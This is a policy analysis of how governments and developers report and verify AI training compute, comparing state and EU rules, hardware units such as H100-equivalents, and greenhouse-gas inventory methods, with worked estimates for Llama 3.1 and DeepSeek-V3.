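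Large developers in New York must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments every quarter, and renew a disclosure statement at least every two years or when ownership changes.

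The summaries and incident reports go to DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes the safety reports as confidential and proposes that states share them over a platform that financial regulators already use. The public will get DIGIT's annual report and the companies' published frameworks.

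New York is setting up some outside checks. A new center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

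California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their own frameworks, though this ban might not cover a false compute figure. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers.

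Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of safety compliance, a difference from the other two states according to The Paypers. The auditor would check whether the company did what it promised in its safety framework. The audit might include compute if the framework tied certain safeguards to a given amount of training, but otherwise it would not need to.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that misled its auditor would face no penalty under the accord itself.

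The table lists the arrangements that deal with physical quantities first.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Main content | Who sees it | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Training compute and energy; notification above 10^25 FLOP | EU and national authorities, on request; notifications go to the Commission | Information requests and model evaluations; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
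| EU data-center rules | Data centers of 500 kW or more | Energy, IT power, water, waste heat | Authorities; the public sees totals | Penalties set by each country |
| US energy survey (proposed) | Data centers of 1 MW or more | Energy use and site characteristics | Statistics agency; the public sees totals | Undecided whether answers are mandatory |
| China's industry statistics | Industry ministry | National computing capacity | Public | No figures by developer to check |
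| China's AI registration | Providers of certain public AI services | Algorithm details and security assessment | Regulator; the public sees a list of services | Regulator's review before launch |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, incidents | Frameworks public; incidents go to the state | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, incidents, quarterly risk summaries | Frameworks public; the rest goes to DIGIT | DIGIT and university center; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
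| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Similar to California | Similar to California | Independent compliance audits |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls | No legal duty to publish | Outside auditor; no legal penalty |

### What developers choose to publish

Since the laws don't require companies to publish compute figures, outsiders depend on what companies volunteer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much they disclose. For the 2025 edition, the team scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the compute or energy it used to build its main model. Some companies prepared their own reports for the index, and the team gathered public information on the others.

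The 13 companies' average transparency score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Stricter indicators account for part of the decline, so the companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training compute, training data and the effects of models after release were among the subjects on which the companies were least open. Ten companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact, which includes energy use.

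The index measures whether a company published a figure, not whether the figure is correct, so a developer could score well with a wrong number. A developer could also meet all its EU duties and get no credit for compute if it reported its compute only to the AI Office.

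## What unit could AI development be counted in?

Before developers or states can declare how much AI computing they have or use, they need a unit that makes their figures comparable. Emissions reporting had the same problem, because a tonne of methane warms the planet far more than a tonne of carbon dioxide. AI chips also differ widely, so an operation on one is not always equivalent to an operation on another.

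### How CO2-equivalent makes gases addable

Emissions inventories weight each gas by its global warming potential, which compares its warming effect with that of carbon dioxide over a chosen period. The period matters because methane lasts only about 12 years in the air, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. In the IPCC's 2013 assessment, a tonne of methane counts as 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but only 28 over 100 years.

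The 100-year period in UN reporting is a policy choice, since physics cannot determine how much the next 20 years matter compared with the 80 after that. The choice can change which of two countries is the larger emitter. Suppose one country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane, and another emits 140 million and 0.2 million. Measured over 100 years, the second country is the larger emitter, with about 146 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent to the first's 128 million. Measured over 20 years, the first is larger, with 184 million to the second's 157 million or so.

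The values have also changed as the science improved. Methane's 100-year value was 21 in the IPCC's 1995 assessment and 25 in 2007. These revisions did little harm because inventories also list each gas in tonnes, so anyone can recalculate old totals with new values or a different period.

### The candidates for AI

Six units are already in use for AI hardware or training:

| Unit | What it measures | What it hides | Who can observe it |
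|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Operations performed in a training run or a year | Precision and purpose of the work | The developer, from its logs |
| Peak FLOP/s | The most operations chips could perform each second | Memory, connections between chips, idle time | Anyone who knows the models and numbers of chips |
| H100-equivalents | Peak 8-bit speed relative to Nvidia's H100 chip | The same, plus any 4-bit ability | The same |
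| Chip count | Number of processors | Differences between models | Owners, makers, sellers and on-site inspectors |
| Megawatts | Electrical capacity or consumption | Efficiency of the chips, and non-AI computing | Owners and utilities; outsiders can estimate it |
| Total processing performance (US export rules) | Peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers | Memory, connections between chips, idle time | Chip makers and regulators, from specifications |

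Total FLOP counts the operations the chips performed, but estimating it from the hardware requires a figure for utilization, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips fall short of their peak when they wait for data or when equipment fails. For example, 15,000 H100s could perform at most 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a threshold of 10^26. The chips would perform 9.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilization, which is below the threshold, but would exceed it at 50%. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips but not their utilization could not tell whether the run exceeded the threshold.

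Peak speed avoids this problem, but it depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Developers first trained models with 32-bit numbers, then moved to 16-bit and later 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles computing efficiency, according to a chip-company executive quoted in the Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). A claim of 10^20 operations per second could therefore describe about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits.

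The US export rules of October 2023 largely remove this ambiguity by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure whether one uses its 8-bit speed (1,979 trillion operations per second × 8) or its 16-bit speed, which is half as high. Regulators designed the measure to decide which chips need an export license, but one could also add up the scores of all the chips in a country.

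### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's to get its value in H100 equivalents (H100e). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed, according to its *FAQ*. The H100 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so a chip that matched it at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would count as half an H100e, although it would get the H100's full score under the export rules.

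Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's speed as 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second, twice Epoch's divisor. The higher figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch halves it because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity. The two figures are easy to confuse. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5 H100s, or roughly 5 × 10^15. Another ChinaTalk article, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, gives 10 × 10^15 for the same chip, probably the figure with sparsity.

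Theoretical peaks can also overstate a chip's performance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, attributes only 75% of the increase in theoretical peak between Huawei's Ascend 910 and 910B chips to an actual improvement in hardware performance.

A bigger weakness of H100e is that it ignores memory. To generate a word for a single user, a chip has to read all the model's weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose the weights take up 50 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, enough for about 67 words. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under US export limits, reads 4 terabytes a second, enough for 80 words. Yet the H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e because its arithmetic is much slower. (Serving many users at once makes arithmetic more important, since the chip can reuse the weights it has read.)

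The right conversion therefore depends on the workload. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that, after adjusting for price, Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) perform nearly the same as the older H200 on many kinds of inference, 1.5 times as well in training, and up to 5 times as well on the inference that suits them best. Choosing a workload is similar to choosing a time horizon for methane. Epoch's choice of 8-bit arithmetic favors training, which is reasonable for a regime meant mainly to limit large training runs, but less so for one concerned with how many copies of a model a country can run.

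### Why megawatts are a poor substitute

Outsiders can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, which makes power attractive as a unit, but a megawatt supports very different amounts of computing at different sites. The table uses the latest estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on a site in Inner Mongolia, and *Google Omaha*, on a site in Nebraska, along with estimates for two larger US sites from Epoch AI's data-center directory.

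| Site | IT power (MW) | Estimated compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | about 480 |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | about 840 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | about 790 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 |

Omaha has 1.4 times Horinger's power but about 2.5 times its compute, so comparing them in megawatts would greatly understate the difference in compute. A comparison in megawatts would also put the two larger sites in the wrong order, because New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but about 20% less compute.

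The ratio also changes over time at a single site. Omaha's first building, which opened in 2024, holds about 40,000 H100e on 79 megawatts. The third holds about 111,000 on the same power. Epoch expects a fifth building to open in 2028 with around 400,000, also on the same power. A limit in megawatts would therefore allow about ten times as much computing in 2028 as in 2024.

These ratios are estimates. When Epoch does not know how many chips a site has, it infers the number from the site's power and the chip models the owner probably installed. It assumes Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C at Horinger, and a mix of four types of Google chip at Omaha. If Epoch is wrong about the chip models, its compute figure will be wrong too.

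A figure in megawatts also needs a definition. The 99 sites in Epoch's directory have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, but 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. Their average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

### The missing precision in China's totals

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) states its national total for AI computing in exaflops, each equal to 10^18 operations per second, but it has not always specified which kind of operation it counts. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) defines the unit without mentioning precision. The earlier *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), from the ministry think tank CAICT, estimated global AI computing from six years of server shipments and converted the total to 32-bit terms.

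The ministry's figures for China's AI computing then jumped from 90 exaflops at the end of 2024 (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025) to 748 in the first quarter of 2025 (Digital China Summit, 2025). China is very unlikely to have installed more than seven times its existing stock in three months. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had already put the 2024 total at 725 exaflops, as Gu reported in February 2025.

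A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit figures could explain most of the jump. AI chips have special circuits for short numbers. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 16-bit AI calculations 16 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones. But the ministry may also have started to count more sites, and the published totals do not show which change it made.

For March 2026, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) did give a precision. It reported 1.88 million petaflops (1,880 exaflops) at 16 bits. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 such operations per second, so the total equals about 1.9 million H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is similar, at about 1.8 million H100e. It consists of 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. (ChinaTalk's headline estimate of 2.8 million also includes chips that Chinese users rent abroad.)

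The close match may be partly luck. ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled chips alone ranges from about 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e, and it is unclear whether the official total includes them. But without the note on precision, an analyst might have assumed 8-bit operations, converted the same total into 950,000 H100e, and concluded that China was hiding half of its chips.

The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) shows how large such errors can be. Its headline compares the ministry's total with the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers based on a 64-bit test. The article says the two are not directly comparable, and the ministry's 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230 by the Top500's standard. The difference in precision therefore inflates the gap 8 to 16 times. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in coverage, since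 China no longer submits its most advanced machines and the list was never a count of AI data centers. According to HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, supercomputer specialists do have a convention that a speed quoted without details usually means the result of the Top500's test.

Later totals for China's computing capacity also don't specify numerical precision. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the figure for June, and Interfax's Russian-language report *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* gives 2,592 exaflops for September. The September total equals 2.6 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit, which seems likely, and 1.3 million if they are 8-bit. The difference is almost as large as the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center in Epoch's directory.

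### Does the unit have to track capability?

Even a precise count of a country's hardware is a poor measure of how capable its AI models are. ChinaTalk's article on unequal compute compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) each. The first has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the most advanced in a few closely connected data centers. The second has about 7 million chips, most of them old or weak, and its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. In ChinaTalk's view, only the first country could train the next generation of frontier models. Better algorithms further weaken the link between hardware and capability.

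A unit for accounts arguably only has to be stable and agreed. CO2-equivalent is useful because everyone who applies the agreed values to the same emissions gets the same answer, even though it does not measure climate damage. H100e would similarly allow a verifier to check whether a country's declared chips match the chips that manufacturers sold to it, even if the verifier did not know what the chips could achieve.

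This reply works for checking totals but not for setting limits, because a cap in H100e would treat ChinaTalk's two countries as equals. US policymakers have faced this choice. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. His later bill, the SCALE Act, would instead limit exports to chips that perform at most 10% better than the best China can make at scale. The bill's limit is easier to verify because it applies to each type of chip and needs no national total.

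A stable unit is also harder to define for chips than for gases. Methane's warming effect does not depend on how governments count it, but manufacturers can redesign a chip to score low. When the United States restricted chips by arithmetic speed and connection speed in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, with slower connections, for China. A year later, the government tightened the limits on arithmetic, and Nvidia made the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory. A treaty limit in H100e would give every chip maker a reason to design chips this way.

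The technology will also change without any such incentive. Newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which H100e does not account for. ChinaTalk reports that developers already train newer models this way, while Epoch believes most frontier runs still use 8 bits. If 4-bit training becomes normal, H100e will understate the newer chips' performance, and the parties will need to agree on new conversion values.

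Declarations could list the model and number of chips, as emissions inventories list the tonnes of each gas. H100 equivalents (H100e) would then summarize the records, and anyone could apply a different conversion without losing the old data. For example, 100,000 H20s are equivalent to about 15,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but to about 119,000 in memory speed. Declarations of training runs would likewise need to give the numerical precision along with the number of operations.

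## Could compute estimates use graded methods, as inventories do?

A developer can calculate the operations in a training run in more than one way, and the results may differ. Countries have the same problem when they estimate emissions, so the IPCC sorts its methods into three tiers by complexity and advises countries when to use the higher ones. Tier 1 is the basic method, Tier 2 is intermediate, and Tier 3 needs the most data. Higher tiers are generally more accurate, but only if the country has adequate data.

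### One factory in three tiers

Factories make nitric acid, a fertilizer ingredient, by burning ammonia. This also creates nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. Some plants have equipment that destroys most of the gas before it escapes. The GHG Protocol (2023), which sets accounting standards for companies, uses a formula of this form:

emissions = acid produced × emission factor × (1 − share destroyed × share of time the equipment runs)

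Suppose a plant makes 300,000 tonnes of acid a year. Under Tier 1, the compiler knows only the production figure. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines advise assuming that the plant destroys none of its nitrous oxide and using the highest default factor, 9 kilograms of the gas per tonne of acid. The estimate is 2,700 tonnes of nitrous oxide.

Under Tier 2, the compiler also knows the plant's type and equipment. For a medium-pressure plant, the default factor is 7 kilograms. If the equipment destroys 80% of the gas and runs 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 590 tonnes.

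Under Tier 3, the plant measures the gas directly, either continuously or by periodic sampling. If this gives 650 tonnes, the Tier 1 estimate was about four times too high, even though the compiler followed the rules. Real inventories can also vary considerably with the method. When the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment applied the different tiers to Germany's iron and steel industry, it got significantly different emissions estimates for the same categories.

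The high Tier 1 figure is meant to make a country collect data from the plant if it wants credit for its destruction equipment. But the Tier 2 figure depends on the plant's claims about that equipment, and similar claims about destroying HFC-23 are still in doubt. A more detailed method can therefore give a less reliable figure if nobody checks the details.

### Key categories, uncertainty and recalculation

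Few countries have the resources to measure every source. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (2006), a summary of IPCC guidance, recommends concentrating on "key categories", the ones that contribute most to the inventory's overall uncertainty. In the simplest version, compilers rank all categories by emissions and select from the top until they reach 95% of the total. According to the GHG Management Institute, which trains inventory reviewers, compilers with uncertainty figures for each source can instead select the categories that make up 90% of the uncertainty.

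Countries should generally use higher tiers for key categories, and the IPCC provides decision trees to help them choose the best method their data allow. Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, a country that lacks the resources for a higher tier can use Tier 1 even for a key category, but it has to explain why.

Countries also estimate the uncertainty of their figures. When an estimate is the product of two independent quantities, its percentage uncertainty is roughly:

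√(*a*² + *b*²)

Here *a* and *b* are the percentage uncertainties of the two quantities. If the uncertainty is 2% for the plant's production figure and 40% for the emission factor, it is about 40% for the result. A perfect production figure would barely reduce that, so the compiler should spend the money on a better emission factor.

A country that changes its method also has to recalculate its earlier figures. Otherwise, the trend would combine real changes in emissions with the effect of the new method. *Time Series Consistency* (Witi, Romano and colleagues, 2019), the IPCC's chapter on the subject, counts any switch between tiers as a change of method.

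The data needed for the new method often do not exist for earlier years. One solution is to apply both methods to the years that have data for both, then multiply the older figures by the ratio of the new result to the old. For example, suppose the old method gives 100 for 2024 and 120 for 2025, and the new one gives 150 for 2025. The ratio is 1.25, so the revised figure for 2024 is 125. Emissions therefore grew by 20%, not the 50% implied by comparing 150 with 100. This works only if the ratio between the two methods is fairly stable.

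Without such a rule, analysts have to guess how much of the sudden jump in China's official computing total in early 2025 was real. The ministry could have prevented this by also publishing the 2024 total calculated by the new method.

### Three ways to count a training run

In its July guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) describes two common ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model and its training data, and the other from the chips. A third option, still partly hypothetical, is to record the operations as they happen.

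| Method | Calculation | Who can supply the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | 6 × parameters × tokens | The developer; outsiders can count the parameters if the model is public |
| Chip-hours | Chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization | The developer or its cloud provider for chip-hours; the chip maker for peak speed; usually only the developer for utilization |
| Metering | Operations recorded in logs or inferred from sensors | The data-center operator, or a verifier with access to the equipment |

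Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that it is trained on. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Multiplying the parameter by a number and adding the result to a running sum takes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula leaves out some operations that depend on how much text the model processes at once, but these are usually a small part of the total in large models.

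The earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days used the chip-hour method. This method needs no information about the model, which a developer may want to keep secret. A cloud provider could also confirm the chip-hours from its bills, whereas normally only the developer knows how many tokens it used. The weak point is utilization, which has a similar role to the destruction equipment in the nitric acid plant. The lower the utilization a developer reports, the smaller the declared total.

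Metering would avoid the need to assume a utilization figure. Baker and colleagues describe chips that log traces of their own activity, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. They think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Power readings would also have to be converted into a number of operations. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modeling, including estimating a workload's best achievable utilization, among the open problems. For now, a metered figure would mostly come from the developer's own logs.

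### A worked example

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is an old model by now, but Meta published everything that both calculations need. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours on H100 chips and a utilization of 38% to 43%. An H100's peak speed at 16 bits, the precision Meta used, is about 0.989 × 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilization, the chip-hour method gives:

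(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (0.989 × 10^15) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's full range of utilization gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25, or 10% to 25% above the parameter estimate. Lost time could explain much of the difference. When a chip fails and the run has to restart, the hours still count, but the model makes no progress through its data.

This is fairly good agreement, but it depends on Meta's disclosures. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but had to guess the utilization and precision could get very different answers:

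| Assumed utilization | 16-bit peak speed | 8-bit peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 4.4 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

All six figures come from the same chip-hours, but the highest is more than three times the lowest and would put the run above the 10^26 threshold in New York's RAISE Act.

The parameter method can also give a wrong estimate. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token, but many newer models use only a fraction of theirs at a time. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The smaller parameter count is the right one to use, because unused parameters need no arithmetic, and with it the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A regulator who used the larger count would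 get 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the run had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Judging by the Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers have since become less open. For many recent models, outsiders cannot complete either calculation without guessing.

### The EU's 30% margin

The Commission accepts any method, as long as the result is, in the developer's "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A developer that reports 10^25 operations is therefore claiming that the true figure is between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25. The developer must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, and must count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Precision still affects a chip-hour estimate, because the developer has to use the chip's peak speed at the precision used.

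The two estimates of Llama's compute differ by less than 30%, so the margin is realistic for a developer with good records. The Commission's own examples may not all meet it. In its guidelines, the Commission estimates the compute of eight small, unnamed models using one method for each, so no estimate is checked against a second method. For one of them, a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours of training, the Commission assumed 50% utilization and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

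According to the parameter formula, that many operations would be enough to train on about 100 trillion tokens, roughly three times as many as any other language model on the list used. If the model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the most for any of the others, its training took only about 2.2 × 10^23 operations, a third of the Commission's figure. The true utilization was probably far below 50%, or some of the hours went to other work. The discrepancy made no practical difference, since the examples only helped to decide how small a model the rules should cover, but it shows that estimates based on an assumed utilization can be far off.

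Emissions inventories include figures both more and less accurate than the 30% margin the EU would accept. In countries with reliable fuel statistics, estimates of carbon dioxide from fuel are typically accurate to within about 5%, because a tonne of a given fuel always contains about the same amount of carbon. The IPCC's default emission factor for a high-pressure nitric acid plant has an uncertainty of 40%, and estimates of nitrous oxide from farm soils can be wrong by a factor of two or more. The EU's margin is therefore closer to the uncertainty of a default estimate for a single industrial process than to that of a fuel-based estimate.

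The Commission explains the margin partly by noting that developers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. This is a good reason for a wide margin at notification. After training, the developer knows how many tokens it used and how long its chips ran, so the Commission could reasonably ask for a final figure with a narrower margin.

### Would tiers work for compute?

Tiered methods allow small actors to take part. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines supply default values for every sector, so a country with few resources needs only its own activity data. Similarly, a university that trains a small model could report its chip-hours and apply a default utilization rate. Only the largest developers would need detailed logs or, eventually, meters.

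The key-category rule would need changing, however. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations in a year, with 80% going to one run, 16% to a second and the rest to fifty small experiments. To estimate the annual total, an inventory compiler would sensibly concentrate on the two large runs. But if no run may exceed 10^25 operations, the second run, at about 8 × 10^24, matters most. Even a crude method would show that the first run is over the limit, while a small error in measuring the second could hide a violation. For limits on single runs, the required tier should therefore depend on how close the run is to the limit, as well as on its size.

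The main risk is that developers would choose the method that gave the more convenient estimate. Suppose the parameter method gives 9 × 10^24 and the chip-hour method gives 1.1 × 10^25. The estimates are within 30% of each other, but a developer could report the lower one and stay under the EU's threshold. The Commission lets developers choose any method appropriate to what they are estimating, and the guidelines' annex on compute does not require better methods for larger runs.

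Several inventory rules limit this kind of choice. The IPCC expects "bona fide estimates", without any bias that the compiler could have found and removed, so a country should not use a method it knows will give too low a figure. The decision trees restrict which methods countries can use for large sources. Recalculation makes it harder to create an apparent fall in emissions by switching methods, because the new method also lowers the earlier figures. But a country may not follow these rules fully. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment found that China's inventories applied the IPCC guidelines only in part, and lacked continuous data and regular key-category analysis.

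Recalculation would also be less effective for training runs. A country reports the same power stations every year, but a developer trains each model only once and could choose a new method each time. A regulator could instead require both estimates for any run near a threshold, and an explanation of the difference. This would take a developer little extra work, since it already has the records for both.

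The nitric acid rule may be the most useful to copy. A regulator could set a deliberately high default utilization, such as 60%, and let developers use a lower figure only if they had logs to support it. Llama 3.1 405B would count as 6.6 × 10^25 operations without logs and about 4.4 × 10^25 with them. Developers near a limit would then have a reason to keep good records, but also to understate utilization in their logs, so somebody would still have to check them.

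## What computing can a disclosure leave out?

A better method makes an estimate more accurate, but the estimate still covers only what the developer chose to count. A figure's reporting boundary defines which activities, sites and periods it includes. Two developers could use the same method with equal care and still report very different totals if their boundaries differ.

### Boundaries in emissions accounts

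National inventories are territorial, so a country counts the gases released within its borders. The emissions from making an imported car belong to the country with the factory. Suppose a country emits 300 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, including 50 million from making goods for export, and foreign factories and farms emit 220 million tonnes making the goods it imports. Its territorial total is 300 million tonnes. A consumption account, which assigns emissions to the buyer of the product, gives 300 − 50 + 220, or 470 million tonnes. The consumption total is 57% higher, although every figure in both accounts is accurate.

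Governments report fuel for international ships and aircraft as a memo item, a figure listed beside the total but not included in it.

Companies that follow the GHG Protocol's standards divide their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is what the company's own boilers, vehicles and factories emit, scope 2 comes from generating the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products. A power station's scope 1 emissions are also its customers' scope 2 emissions. Adding up every company's report would therefore count many tonnes more than once, but the reports are meant to show what each company can influence.

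A company also has to decide which operations count as its own. If it runs a plant but owns only 40% of it, it can report 40% of the emissions, based on ownership, or all of them, based on control. The GHG Protocol allows either approach, provided the company applies it consistently.

### What happens before the final training run

Published figures for a model's training compute usually cover only the final run, which produced the released model. By then, the developer has typically tested ideas on smaller models, generated training data and abandoned some attempts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much computing a final-run figure leaves out.

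Denain and Wu used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on compute for research and development (R&D). To find the cost of the final runs, they estimated the operations behind each released model, converted them into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They matched the spending with models released about three months later, because developers pay for the compute before a release.

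Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI relied on press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, so part of the year was still a projection. For Anthropic, Epoch AI derived the 2025 split from press reports, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the company's October filing to cover the first half of 2026.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Final runs as a share of R&D | Compute for serving users |
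|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Not covered |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Not covered |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | No estimate | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | No estimate | $2.4 billion for paying customers, up to $0.6 billion for free access |

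The shares are rough estimates. OpenAI's R&D total includes $1 billion of research compute that the company was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Three years would raise the R&D total to $6 billion and lower the final runs' share to 8%. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the Hailuo family of video models and would fall to about 12% without it. Z.ai's share is calculated from a spending total that covers fees to outside compute providers but not hardware of its own.

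Spending is also an imperfect measure of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher than its share of spending. If a final run took 10% of the budget at 40% utilization, and everything else ran at 20%, the final run would account for about 18% of the operations. A developer that declared only the final run would still leave out more than four-fifths of its R&D computing.

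This omission matters little for comparing two finished models, but it is a serious problem if a country has promised to stop developing more advanced ones, because the declaration would leave out most of the work.

### Later training and borrowed capability

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text from a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. If OpenAI had declared only the pre-training of its early reasoning models, such as o1, it would have left out the reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI estimated at 1% to 30% of the compute for the model they were built on.

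The size of this omission depends on whether computing is measured in operations or chip-hours. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model has to generate many attempts. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training and, in their main text, 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. If utilization were 25% for pre-training and 10% for reinforcement learning, a reinforcement-learning phase that added 10% to the operations would add 25% to the chip-hours.

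Developers also use models to write training data for other models, known as synthetic data. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will eventually use 20% of its compute for synthetic data and 35% for experiments. These are only forecasts, but they suggest that a disclosure covering only training runs could leave out more over time.

Distillation is a special case, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, according to Denain and Wu. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens and the model used 100 billion parameters per token (both numbers are guesses), generating them took about 5 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/2,000 of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training Claude took far more computing, and Anthropic had already done it.

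If a disclosure counts only the student model's own training, distillation appears to take very little computing. But if every student's total had to include its teacher's training, the same teacher run would be counted for perhaps dozens of models. Either boundary is defensible, and the better choice depends on whether a regulator wants to know how much computing a company did or how much its model depended on.

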